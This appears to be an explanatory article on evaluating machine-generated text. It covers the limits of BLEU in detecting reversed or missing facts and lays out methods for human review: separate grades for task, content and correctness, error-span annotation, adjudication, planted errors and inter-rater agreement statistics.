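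BLEU-trained models might have learned to repeat phrases from the references without becoming more useful, so Chang and colleagues made two further checks. In an automatic test that looks up each claim on the web, the BLEU-trained models' answers scored as more factual than those of the reward-model version on two sets of questions and about equal on a third, but this test doesn't necessarily show whether an answer addresses the question. Two of the co-authors then compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The two raters agreed only moderately when both had a preference.

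*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* reports that people preferred answers from models trained with learned rewards from PrefBERT, a small neural scorer, to answers from models trained with the traditional metrics ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The comparison didn't include BLEU, so it doesn't directly contradict the BLEUBERI results.

### Agreeing with users while missing a reversal

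These results differ from those for the minimal pairs, where BLEU often scored a reversed statement as high as a correct one. The statements in a minimal pair differ in one fact, while two chatbots' replies to the same prompt usually differ in many ways. One reply may be in the wrong language, leave out half the answer or ignore the requested format, and each of these faults removes many matching words.

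One of the paper's examples is a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reply that scored higher (18 against 10) had headings for both languages and the figure of 6.1 billion, all of which matched the reference. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that BLEU can reflect both format and factual accuracy. It can when the reply words the correct fact as the reference does. But BLEU gives the correct figure no more weight than a matching heading, so a reply with the wrong figure and wording slightly closer to the reference could have scored higher.

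The overall percentage is also a poor measure of how well BLEU detects rare errors. Suppose that in 5% of the pairs, the only important difference is that one reply reverses a fact. If BLEU gave the reversed reply the higher score in all of those pairs, it would need to be right in 78.1% of the others to reach 74.2% overall. If it gave the correct reply the higher score in all of them, it would need only 72.8%. Both are plausible, so 74.2% agreement is compatible with BLEU detecting none of the reversals, all of them, or any share in between.

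The users' votes have a similar limitation. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often doesn't know the answer, and may vote for a clear, well-organised reply without noticing that it gets a fact backwards. BLEU can also score that false reply above the alternative, and so match the user's vote.

### Meaning against fluency

How well BLEU agrees with human ratings also depends on which quality people judged. In 2002, BLEU agreed best with people who rated only how well the English read. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) report in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* that on recent translation systems, BLEU has tended to agree more with judgments of meaning. They used WMT data from 2023 and 2024 in which annotators had marked and classified individual errors, so they could score adequacy and fluency separately.

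In 26% to 33% of the system pairs, depending on the test set, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. BLEU favoured the more adequate system in 71% of those pairs. That suits a reader who cares most about the facts, but the result is partly due to the systems in the data, which differed more in adequacy than in fluency. This difference gives an advantage to any metric that follows adequacy.

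To reduce this imbalance, Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems from the existing translations. One contained the most adequate translation of every sentence, another the second most adequate, and so on, and they did the same for fluency. On this more balanced set, BLEU scored the more adequate system higher in 59% of the pairs where one system was more adequate and the other more fluent.

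BLEU's results were worse where there was no conflict. When one system was better on both adequacy and fluency, the metrics picked it this often in the original data:

| Metric | Picked the better system |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 94% |
| COMET-22 | 90% |
| FluencyX | 84% |
| BLEU | 74% |

FluencyX, a neural metric that the researchers trained to judge fluency from the output alone, scored the better system higher more often than BLEU did. The study averaged BLEU scores over single sentences instead of pooling the n-gram counts across sentences, so standard BLEU might do somewhat better. Even so, BLEU's preference for adequacy is of limited use when it scores the worse system higher in a quarter of the pairs where one system is better in both adequacy and fluency.

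### Uses that the evidence supports

Yang and colleagues' count showed that BLEU remains the usual metric in machine translation research despite the advice to retire it. It is also still used for other tasks. The learner-feedback competition ranked teams by BLEU on its leaderboard, and only 1.4 points separated first place from third.

The evidence better supports using BLEU to check one system after a change, with the same inputs, references and settings. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scores an answer in less than a thousandth of a second, about 48 times faster than the smaller reward model, so developers can run it after every change. A large, unexpected fall in the score is a good reason to look for a fault such as missing text, broken characters or output in the wrong language.

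Suppose a translation system has a BLEU score of 40 with outputs as long as the references, and a software fault then makes it return nothing for 5% of the sentences. If the remaining outputs have the same precisions as before and the sentences are similar in length, the brevity penalty lowers the score to 37.9. Looking at the penalty separately from the precisions would also show that the problem is missing text.

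BLEU scores from the same test set can also help compare systems that work in similar ways, especially in translation and with several good references. A gap of more than five points is worth taking seriously, though the wording may still favour one system. A developer can use smaller gaps to decide what to test next, but needs human judgments before claiming an improvement.

An unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier test set of 20-word sentences, reversing the meaning of 5% of them lowered a perfect score only to 99.3, while returning nothing for 5% would lower it to 94.9. A regression check based on BLEU is therefore much more likely to reveal missing sentences than reversed ones.

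## How should people review outputs for task, content and correctness?

To find a reversed fact, someone has to read the output, and the grades have to record what the reader found. One grade for overall quality isn't enough, because a satisfying reply can still be false. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Correction of Faulty Background Knowledge Based on Condition Aware and Revise Transformer*, tested systems that answer messages from online shoppers. Five customer service workers read the replies to 300 messages. They marked whether each reply agreed with the facts of the order, such as its delivery status, and separately rated how satisfactory it was on a five-point scale. Some of the results were:

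| System | BLEU | Replies that agreed with the order | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stock reply every time | 2.1 | 58% | 1.38 |
| TA-seq2seq | 49.5 | 71% | 3.26 |
| BERT | 61.3 | 59% | 3.59 |
| CAR-Transformer | 84.7 | 86% | 4.20 |

BERT chose its replies without seeing the status of the order. It beat TA-seq2seq on BLEU and satisfaction, but its replies agreed with the order less often, and hardly more often than the stock reply did. Anyone choosing between the two by BLEU or satisfaction would therefore have picked the system that got more orders wrong. The three measures don't always conflict, since CAR-Transformer did best on all of them.

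### Deciding what counts as success

Before anyone reads the outputs, the organiser of the review should list what a good answer to each instruction must contain. An organiser who writes the list afterwards may adjust it to suit the outputs without noticing. For the stroke question, the answer must state the trial's main finding in one sentence, naming the drug, its effect on strokes and the patients. If the source says that the trial enrolled only people over 70 and that strokes were equally common with the drug and with a placebo, the answer must include both facts.

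How many errors are tolerable also depends on how the text will be used. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) estimates that a published sports story should have fewer than one factual error on average, and preferably 0.1. For medical reports that support clinical decisions, it suggests fewer than 0.001 errors per report.

The organiser also has to decide how to treat a statement that is true but isn't in the source. Thomson and Reiter studied systems that write basketball reports from game statistics. If a system invented the next opponent and happened to be right, they did not count an error, because they thought readers care about what really happened. Their annotators could check facts on any websites they normally used. That policy suits sports news and general questions better than summaries and translations, because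 readers assume that everything in a summary or translation comes from the source.

### Three questions, in order

Here is a form for the stroke question, with one borderline answer for each part:

| Question | Pass | Fail | Borderline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** does the output do what was asked? | It states a finding, even a wrong or incomplete one | It refuses, changes the subject, copies the input or uses the wrong language | "The trial tested whether the drug prevents strokes in older patients." Fail: this is the topic, not the finding |
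| **Content:** does it have every required point and nothing unsupported? | It covers the drug, the effect and the patients, and adds nothing | It leaves out a required point or adds one that isn't in the source | "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients, probably because the dose was too low." Fail, unless the source gives that reason |
| **Correctness:** is what it states true to the source? | Everything it says about points in the source is right | It gets at least one of them wrong | "The drug increased the risk of stroke in older patients." Fail: the trial found no difference |

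Reviewers need examples like these because the short definitions leave room for argument, often about format instructions. An output that gives the finding in two sentences instead of one has still done the task, so the reviewer can pass it and note a minor error. A file in an invalid format should fail, because it may be useless to the program that has to read it. WMT (2026) announced that its translation competition would add instructions on matters such as formality, glossaries and file formats, and would treat failure to follow them as a translation error. A review guide should specify which of these errors are serious enough to fail an output.

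Reviewers should not grade an output for content or correctness if it fails on task. Advice to consult a doctor contains no false statement, so a reviewer could pass it on correctness even though it fails on task. Suppose a system refuses 50 of 100 requests and gets a fact wrong in five of the 50 it answers, so 90% of its answers are correct. Counting the refusals as correct would raise the figure to 95%, and more refusals would raise it further. The organiser should also report the share of all requests whose outputs passed on task, content and correctness, which in this example is at most 45%.

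Reviewers still grade an incomplete answer for correctness, because it may also be false. They should check content first, since finding each required point in the output shows them which claims to verify.

### Sorting failures by kind

Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions*, used similar distinctions to grade systems that draw a conclusion from one or two premises. One example has the premises "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely". The reference conclusion is "RSA lets people exchange messages securely". The study had six categories, including one for valid conclusions with small grammar mistakes and one for incomprehensible text. The other four are below, with an invented output for each and its BLEU score:

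| Output | Category in the study | Fails on | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely | Repeats premises | Task | 41.1 |
| RSA does not let people exchange messages securely | Incompatible | Correctness | 36.6 |
| RSA lets people sign documents | Unsupported | Content | 0 |
| With RSA, people can send each other messages securely | Valid | Nothing | 0 |

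The third output is true, since people do use RSA for digital signatures, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

The category for repeated premises was useful on 100 examples from a set of science questions. A model called MNLI BART usually repeated a premise, and only 8% of its conclusions were valid, compared with 73% for the researchers' own model. Yet MNLI BART had better perplexity, which measures how improbable the reference conclusion is under a model. Bostrom and colleagues explain that the reference conclusions share many words with the premises, so a model that tends to copy also assigns them a high probability. This is the same problem as with the copy baseline, although perplexity doesn't count n-grams.

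The first author graded the outputs in shuffled order without knowing which model had written each one. The last author regraded some of them and found a similar share valid, though the two differed slightly over how to classify the failures. Each output could go into only one category, so if a conclusion repeated one premise and contradicted the other, only one of those faults would have been recorded. Separate grades for content and correctness avoid this problem. They would also have helped in the SemEval explanation task, where a denial and a paraphrase of a false claim could get the same grade.

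Fluency needs its own grade because it can otherwise outweigh accuracy. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of judging English–German translations by 12 systems and a professional translator. When annotators marked individual errors, the professional translation ranked clearly first. When they only gave each passage an overall score from 0 to 100, it fell into the second-ranked group. The paper suggests that overall scores are more sensitive to fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors marked in the professional translation.

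### The stroke outputs on the form

Reviewers would fill in the form for the four stroke outputs as follows. The organiser adds the BLEU column after they have finished.

| Output | BLEU | Task | Content | Correctness | Marked words and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce the risk of stroke in older patients | 74.3 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | "did reduce": major |
| The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke | 71.7 | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Patient group missing: major |
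| Please consult the doctor about the risk of stroke in older patients | 53.3 | **Fail** | – | – | Whole sentence: major |
| Stroke risk among elderly patients was not lowered by the drug | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |

All four sentences are fluent, so a fluency grade would not distinguish them. Averaging it with the other grades would only raise the overall scores of the three faulty sentences.

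The reversed finding and the finding without its patient group are less than three BLEU points apart, and they would tie at two passes each if the organiser only counted passes. But a doctor who believes the reversed finding may prescribe a drug that doesn't work, while one who reads the incomplete finding may wrongly apply it to younger patients. The developer would also have to fix different faults, since one system inverted a claim and the other left out a qualification.

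The grade for the incomplete finding depends on the source. If the trial had included all ages, and the drug had reduced the risk of stroke for everyone except older patients, "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke" would be false as well as incomplete. The BLEU score would not change, because the reference would be the same.

### Marking the words that are wrong

A "fail" on correctness doesn't show what the reviewer objected to. If reviewers also mark the faulty words, another person can check the objection and a developer can look for a pattern. Translation researchers have the most experience with this. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each faulty stretch of text, choose a type of error such as terminology or style, and rate it as minor or major. A common formula turns the marks into a score:

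$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

Kocmi and colleagues proposed a faster method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators still mark errors as minor or major, but they don't classify them by type, and they then score the passage from 0 to 100. In the English–German comparison, ESA took about 34 seconds per passage and MQM took 49. Each method agreed with an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation about which system was better in 94.9% of the pairs.

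The ESA tutorial teaches annotators to score translations of "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside") like this:

| Translation | Mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside | None | 100 |
| The dog walked outside | "walked", minor | 80 |
| The dog stayed inside | "stayed inside", major | 20 |
| The walked outside | "dog" missing, major | 5 |

With a single scale, someone has to decide whether a missing fact is worse than a reversed one, and here the missing dog is worse. In the MQM formula, a reversed fact counts as much as five awkward phrases. Kocmi and colleagues found that a similar ratio, 4.8 to 1, best matched the annotators' own overall scores. But no number of polished phrases makes up for a reversed trial result, so a review of facts should report major correctness errors separately. It should also report them per output or per hundred words, because longer texts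 have room for more errors.

ESA is a good basis for the three-question form if reviewers also label each mark as concerning task, content, correctness or fluency. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a newer translation method called RATE similarly distinguishes errors of meaning from other errors and scores accuracy and fluency separately.

The number of errors marked depends heavily on the annotators. Using MQM on the same translations, the annotators that Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 errors per passage, while those in the earlier evaluation had marked 3.37. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that RATE's annotators, highly skilled professionals, found 90% of the errors marked in an official WMT evaluation that used ESA, while the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors that RATE's annotators marked. Some of the extra marks may reflect taste,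 but error counts are clearly comparable only when the same people, or people with the same training, have read all the outputs.

WMT nevertheless now relies on these methods more than on automatic scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers published an automatic ranking but said that the human ranking was more reliable and would replace it. For 2026, they planned to drop the automatic ranking and have people evaluate every system, except obviously broken ones, with a method based on ESA.

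### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need the instruction, the source and the list of required points. They use the instruction to judge the task and the source to judge correctness. A reference can help as one example of a good answer, but a reviewer who has only the reference may mark down an output for different wording, as BLEU does. The reference may also be vague or wrong. For example, the output "The drug increased the risk of stroke in older patients" doesn't contradict a reference that says the drug "did not reduce" the risk, and only the source shows that the output is false. Reviewers who can't read the source language need a careful translation.

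The organiser should hide the systems' names and BLEU scores, and shuffle the outputs. A reviewer who sees a score of 74 next to one answer and 0 next to another will probably look harder for faults in the second. Reviewers may still come to recognise a system's style, which matters most when they built one of the systems, as in the deduction study.

Reviewers can grade several outputs for the same instruction side by side, which saves them from rereading the source. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators on English–Japanese translations. Grading one translation at a time took 77.8 seconds per passage, and grading three together took 53.7. The translators also agreed with each other somewhat better. A strong translation lowered the scores of those shown beside it by only about half a point out of 100, and mixing the systems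 at random spreads that effect evenly.

Better instructions also helped, before any side-by-side grading. Zouhar and colleagues divided the 100-point scale into steps of five and described what each range meant. For example, 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision. They also gave clear rules for awkward cases, such as always counting unsupported extra text as a major error and giving a translation in the wrong language 0. With these changes, the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and the annotators found more errors but took 11% longer.

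### From pilot to final grade

A pilot on a few outputs shows where the guide is unclear. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) gave twelve students 15 practice items before they judged pairs of sentences in Quebec French. The researchers then met with the students to give feedback, adjusted the guidelines and left the practice items out of the final data. For a review of facts, the practice items should include a reversal, an omission, an off-task answer and a correct answer in unfamiliar words.

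Thomson and Reiter changed their procedure considerably after piloting it. Annotators struggled with linguistic categories such as "incorrect referring expression", so the researchers replaced them with simpler ones, mainly wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong words. They also tried a glossary because people disagreed about what the basketball term "frontcourt" covers, but dropped it because annotators who thought they knew the term might not look it up.

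Applicants for the annotation work also had to pass a test by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a sample story. Of the 18 applicants, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed then each checked the same 21 computer-written basketball stories, and together they found 418 errors, about 20 per story.

One example is a story in which the Grizzlies had a "strong first half" and "out-scored the Suns 59-42", when the Suns actually led 52–46. Annotators had to mark both numbers and the words "strong" and "out-scored", and supply corrections. Writing a correction makes a reviewer look up the fact and shows the organiser whether the reviewer understood it. Another category covers sentences that are literally true but misleading. "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" gives the right number, but placing it after a sentence about the Grizzlies implies that he played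 for them, when he played for the Suns. On the three-question form, this would be a correctness error.

Some false sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If a story credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's points and rebounds, an annotator could mark both numbers as wrong or just the name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the correction that marks the fewest errors. Without such a rule, two people who found the same mistake could report different counts.

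The method is slow: *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) reports that an experienced annotator can take 30 minutes to check a 300-word text. With three annotators, each story cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. *Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a later competition whose organisers still used the procedure on 90 texts. The method also covers only part of the three-question form, because annotators look for mistakes in what the story says. A story that gave only the correct final score would have no errors, so reviewers need the list of required points to check for missing content.

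After the pilot, at least two reviewers should grade each output independently, and an adjudicator should settle their disagreements. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that error marks improved when someone revised them, even when the annotators were experts. But a reviewer who has seen a colleague's marks can no longer grade independently, so revision should come after the independent grading. The organiser should keep the original grades, because agreement can't be measured without them.

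The adjudicator has to resolve disagreements about task first. If a reviewer fails an output on task and the adjudicator overrules that grade, the reviewer still has to grade the output's content and correctness.

Thomson and Reiter used three annotators and took the majority view, and found that using five made little difference. A majority vote is risky for reversals, though. When only two annotators marked an error, the third had usually missed it. Two people can also miss the same "not" and outvote the one who caught it, so an adjudicator should check every correctness failure against the source, even if only one reviewer reported it.

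Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators scored the original higher than the damaged copy in 86% of cases, but marked the random words only 56% of the time. A fluent output with one reversed claim is a better test for a review of facts, because reviewers are most likely to overlook that kind of error.

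### Letting a reader act on the text

Another way to evaluate an output is to have someone use it and check the result. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2019) does this with a game in which a listener reads a description and picks one of three colours. The researchers collected 1,912 descriptions that identified the right colour, 1,343 that also fitted another one (such as "Blue" when there were two blues), and 1,909 that pointed to a wrong one. Scores based on the listener's choice matched these three groups better than BLEU and three other overlap metrics did. The test somewhat favoured the listener-based scores, because the researchers had kept a description in the good group only if at least two of three listeners chose correctly.

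The same idea works for the stroke outputs. A reader sees one output, without the source, and answers two questions. A careful reader would probably answer as follows:

| Output | Did the drug lower the risk of stroke? | Which patients did the trial cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed finding | Yes (wrong) | Older patients |
| Finding without its patient group | No | Can't tell |
| Advice to consult a doctor | Can't tell | Can't tell |
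| Correct paraphrase | No | Older patients |

The answers separate the four outputs as the three grades do, but readers don't need to learn a grading scale. "Can't tell" has to be an option, or readers will guess and sometimes be right. Each reader can see only one of the four outputs, because answering about one would influence their answer about the next. A reader who already knows the trial may answer correctly from memory.

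This method tests only the facts that the questions cover. If an output adds that the drug causes headaches, neither question will reveal it. Evaluation by use is therefore best for a few facts that readers will act on, such as a dose, a deadline or who owes money to whom. Reviewers who have the source can check the rest.

### Recording what the grades mean

Like "fluency", "correctness" could mean several things, such as agreement with the source, truth in the real world or good grammar, and a table of results doesn't show which. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that published human evaluations often leave out details needed to repeat them.

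*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* provides a standard form for those details. Researchers fill in one form for each experiment, even if it measures several qualities. *Preregistering NLP Research* lists 20 of the form's questions, including how the researchers chose the outputs, how they trained the evaluators, what the evaluators saw and which quality they judged. Researchers can answer most of them before the study begins, which makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results.

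For the stroke review, the datasheet should define "correctness" as agreement with the trial report, and state that off-task outputs have no correctness grade and that reviewers saw the source but not the BLEU scores. It should also describe how the adjudicator settled disagreements.

A completed datasheet can still be hard to interpret. Beauchemin and colleagues filled one in for a study in which language models chose between two sentences, and they ticked "content selection" as the systems' task. In the datasheet, that term means choosing which facts a generated text will express. Researchers can avoid such confusion by publishing the instructions and borderline examples that the reviewers used.

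## How far can the reviewers be trusted?

Two reviewers who fill in the same form will still disagree about some outputs. How often they agree is the usual evidence that their grades are reliable, but the figure is easy to misread when most outputs are good. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 outputs for correctness:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 85 | 5 |
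| **Reviewer A fails** | 5 | 5 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 90 of 100 outputs, so their raw agreement is 90%. But it would also have been 90% if reviewer B had passed every output without reading it, because reviewer A passed 90.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. Each reviewer passes 90% of the outputs and fails 10%. If they assigned those grades at random, they would both pass an output 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

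$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, the score the reviewer who passes everything would get, means agreement no better than chance.

The prevalence-adjusted figure sets chance agreement at 50%, whatever grades the reviewers gave, so it is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. It only rescales raw agreement, so the reviewer who passes everything would also get 0.80.

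| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | How often the reviewers gave the same grade |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | How far they beat chance, given how often each of them failed an output |
| Prevalence-adjusted figure | 0.80 | What kappa would be at the same raw agreement if passes and failures were equally common |
| Agreement on failures | 50% | How often one reviewer also failed an output that the other had failed |

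The last row is the most useful for a review looking for reversed facts. Each reviewer failed ten outputs, but only five outputs failed with both.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers were careless. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the faulty outputs and wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, independently of the other:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Raw agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted |
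|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. When real faults are rare, kappa falls because a larger share of the reported failures are false alarms, which the other reviewer seldom repeats. Kappas are therefore comparable only between reviews with similar failure rates. They are also imprecise with only 100 outputs, where the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

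*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how papers describe human evaluations, reports both figures for its own work. On yes-or-no questions about five papers, its coders agreed with the lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 61%. A sample paragraph later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise. Publishing the four counts, as in the first table above, lets readers check such figures.

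### Experts and crowd workers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues tested how much the choice of reviewers matters. They compared ten translations, including human ones, of each of 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English passages from the 2020 WMT competition. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors using MQM, with three of them reading each passage. Another six professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same passages from 0 to 6.

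The original WMT evaluation had used crowd workers for Chinese–English and a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. The human translations ranked as follows:

| Human translation | Original evaluation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
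| Chinese–English A | Not graded | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The two middle columns use the same scale, so the difference between them comes mostly from who did the rating, although the professionals also gave three ratings per passage and the crowd workers gave one.

The paraphrased translation is the most relevant to BLEU, which is biased against rewording. Linguists had reworded an existing reference as much as they could, and the researchers and translators in the original evaluation ranked the result last. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate, but the original ranking suggests that the preference isn't limited to crowd workers. Grades from reviewers who share this preference can't correct BLEU's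 bias.

Those translation systems are now old, but a recent comparison also found large differences between groups of reviewers. *Beyond Prompts* used 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, many by large language models. The researchers counted how many of the errors marked by two professional linguists other people also found:

| Reviewers | All errors found | Severe errors found |
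|---|---|---|
| A third professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Assessors grading translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Assessors grading one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| Original WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. Their marks were closer to the linguist's than to those of the WMT annotators, who had followed a different procedure, so instructions and working conditions seem to matter at least as much as professional training. The WMT annotators' main fault was overlooking errors. The marks they did make were usually sound, and the linguists had also marked 62% of them, compared with 44% of the third linguist's marks.

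Experts also miss many errors, or at least disagree about what counts as one. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation on the same translations. When one annotator marked an error, another marked overlapping words only about half the time. When one annotator found no errors in a passage, another agreed only about one time in ten. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long passages, in which annotators often disagree about whether a small imperfection is an error. Annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones. Reviewers who check facts can avoid some of these disputes by judging only whether the output gets a point in the source wrong.

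### What reviewers overlook

Readers may miss a reversed fact in fluent writing because nothing awkward makes them stop. The evidence for this is indirect. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement between readers, corrected for chance, was close to zero.

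The researchers then classified 150 of the readers' explanations. Comments about form, such as spelling or style, made up 47% of the labels, and comments about content 25%. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55% at most, though worked examples made readers pay more attention to content.

Recognising machine writing and finding a false statement are different skills, so a reader who fails at one may do well at the other. The study does show where untrained readers look first. A direct test would be to plant the same logical reversal in a polished text and a clumsy one, and count how many reviewers catch it in each.

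In more recent studies, some groups of readers recognised machine text better than others. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-written texts and 64% of the human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Reviewers who are familiar with a system's writing may also be better at noticing its typical errors, but these studies didn't test that.

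Reviewers who can't see the source, like the monolingual judges in the 2002 BLEU study, can't reliably recognise a reversal. In the original Chinese–English evaluation that Freitag and colleagues re-examined, crowd workers compared the output with a human reference without seeing the source. Their ranking correlated negatively with that of the professionals who marked errors.

Access to the source can't explain all of that difference, because the people and the method also changed. The crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale could see the Chinese source but still barely distinguished the translations, and their eight highest average scores were within 0.12 points of each other. Reviewers need the source, along with the skill and time to check translations against it.

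Reviewers also need the surrounding text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that only the context reveals. "It did not lower the risk" may be true if "it" refers to the placebo and false if it refers to the drug.

Reviewers may tire as they work, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to judge whether news items were real or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly chose "fake". However, the reported counts are inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgments. The 30-item figure is therefore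 a reason to schedule breaks, but not a tested limit. The study also varied only the number of items, not their length, so it can't show whether one long report tires a reviewer more than several short ones.

### Repeating published evaluations

If human grades are reliable, another team should be able to repeat an evaluation and get similar results. ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz, tried to test this on published studies of generated text and had trouble finding any it could repeat. According to *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), only 13% of papers were practical to repeat and had enough information available. The team then found flaws in all but one of the experiments it had selected. In a blog post about the project, *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, Reiter (2023) adds that most authors could not or would not supply detailed information.

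These findings show that other researchers usually can't check the original conclusions, which may still be correct. When Freitag and colleagues did re-evaluate existing translations, with different people and methods, the ranking changed substantially.

Reporting was still poor in more recent work. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, and looked for 20 details that another team would need. The median paper reported seven. About half described the guidelines that the evaluators followed, 46% reported agreement, and around 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. Only 6% mentioned filtering out poor-quality grades, for example with attention checks. The coders gave credit for any information, however brief, so these percentages overstate how thorough the reporting was.

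### Random disagreement and shared blind spots

Whether human grades are too noisy to correct a metric depends on the kind of error the reviewers make.

The reviewers described earlier catch 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly fail 2% of good ones. If 5% of one system's outputs are faulty and 10% of another's are, they will fail about 5.9% of the first system's outputs and 9.8% of the second's. This gap is smaller than the real one but still obvious, given enough outputs. In the earlier example with 20-word sentences, the same doubling of errors lowered BLEU only from 99.3 to 98.6.

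More reviewers also help if their misses are independent. Two reviewers would both miss only 4% of the faulty outputs, and three would all miss less than 1%. False alarms increase, but an adjudicator can remove those. Three reviewers would between them wrongly fail almost 6% of the good outputs.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. If a fifth of the logical reversals can be detected only by checking the source, and no reviewer has it, a hundred reviewers will miss that fifth just as one would. They may still agree closely, because they are all wrong about the same outputs.

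*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a case in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary on four qualities. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the average of all five was statistically reliable, at about 0.83 out of 1. Yet that average barely correlated with the experts' average, at between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on the quality. The correlation was lowest for consistency, which in SummEval means factual agreement with the article.

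Hiring more crowd workers of the same kind would not have closed this gap. By the standard correction for random error, even an unlimited number would raise the highest correlation only from 0.072 to about 0.08. The crowd workers' ratings depended partly on the article being summarized but showed no detectable difference between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the experts did distinguish between the systems.

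Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first ratings before the second, which probably increased their agreement. Still, the crowd workers' agreement alone would not have shown that other careful readers reached entirely different judgments.

Planted errors can reveal a blind spot that reviewers share, because the organiser knows where the errors are. Suppose the organiser reverses a fact in each of 20 good outputs, and two reviewers each miss eight of the errors. If their misses are independent, about three errors should be missed by both (8 × 8 / 20 = 3.2). If they both miss the same eight, a third reviewer with the same training and materials will probably miss them too. The organiser should then find out what those eight have in common, such as a technical term or a fact buried in a long source,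 and revise the instructions or replace the reviewers.

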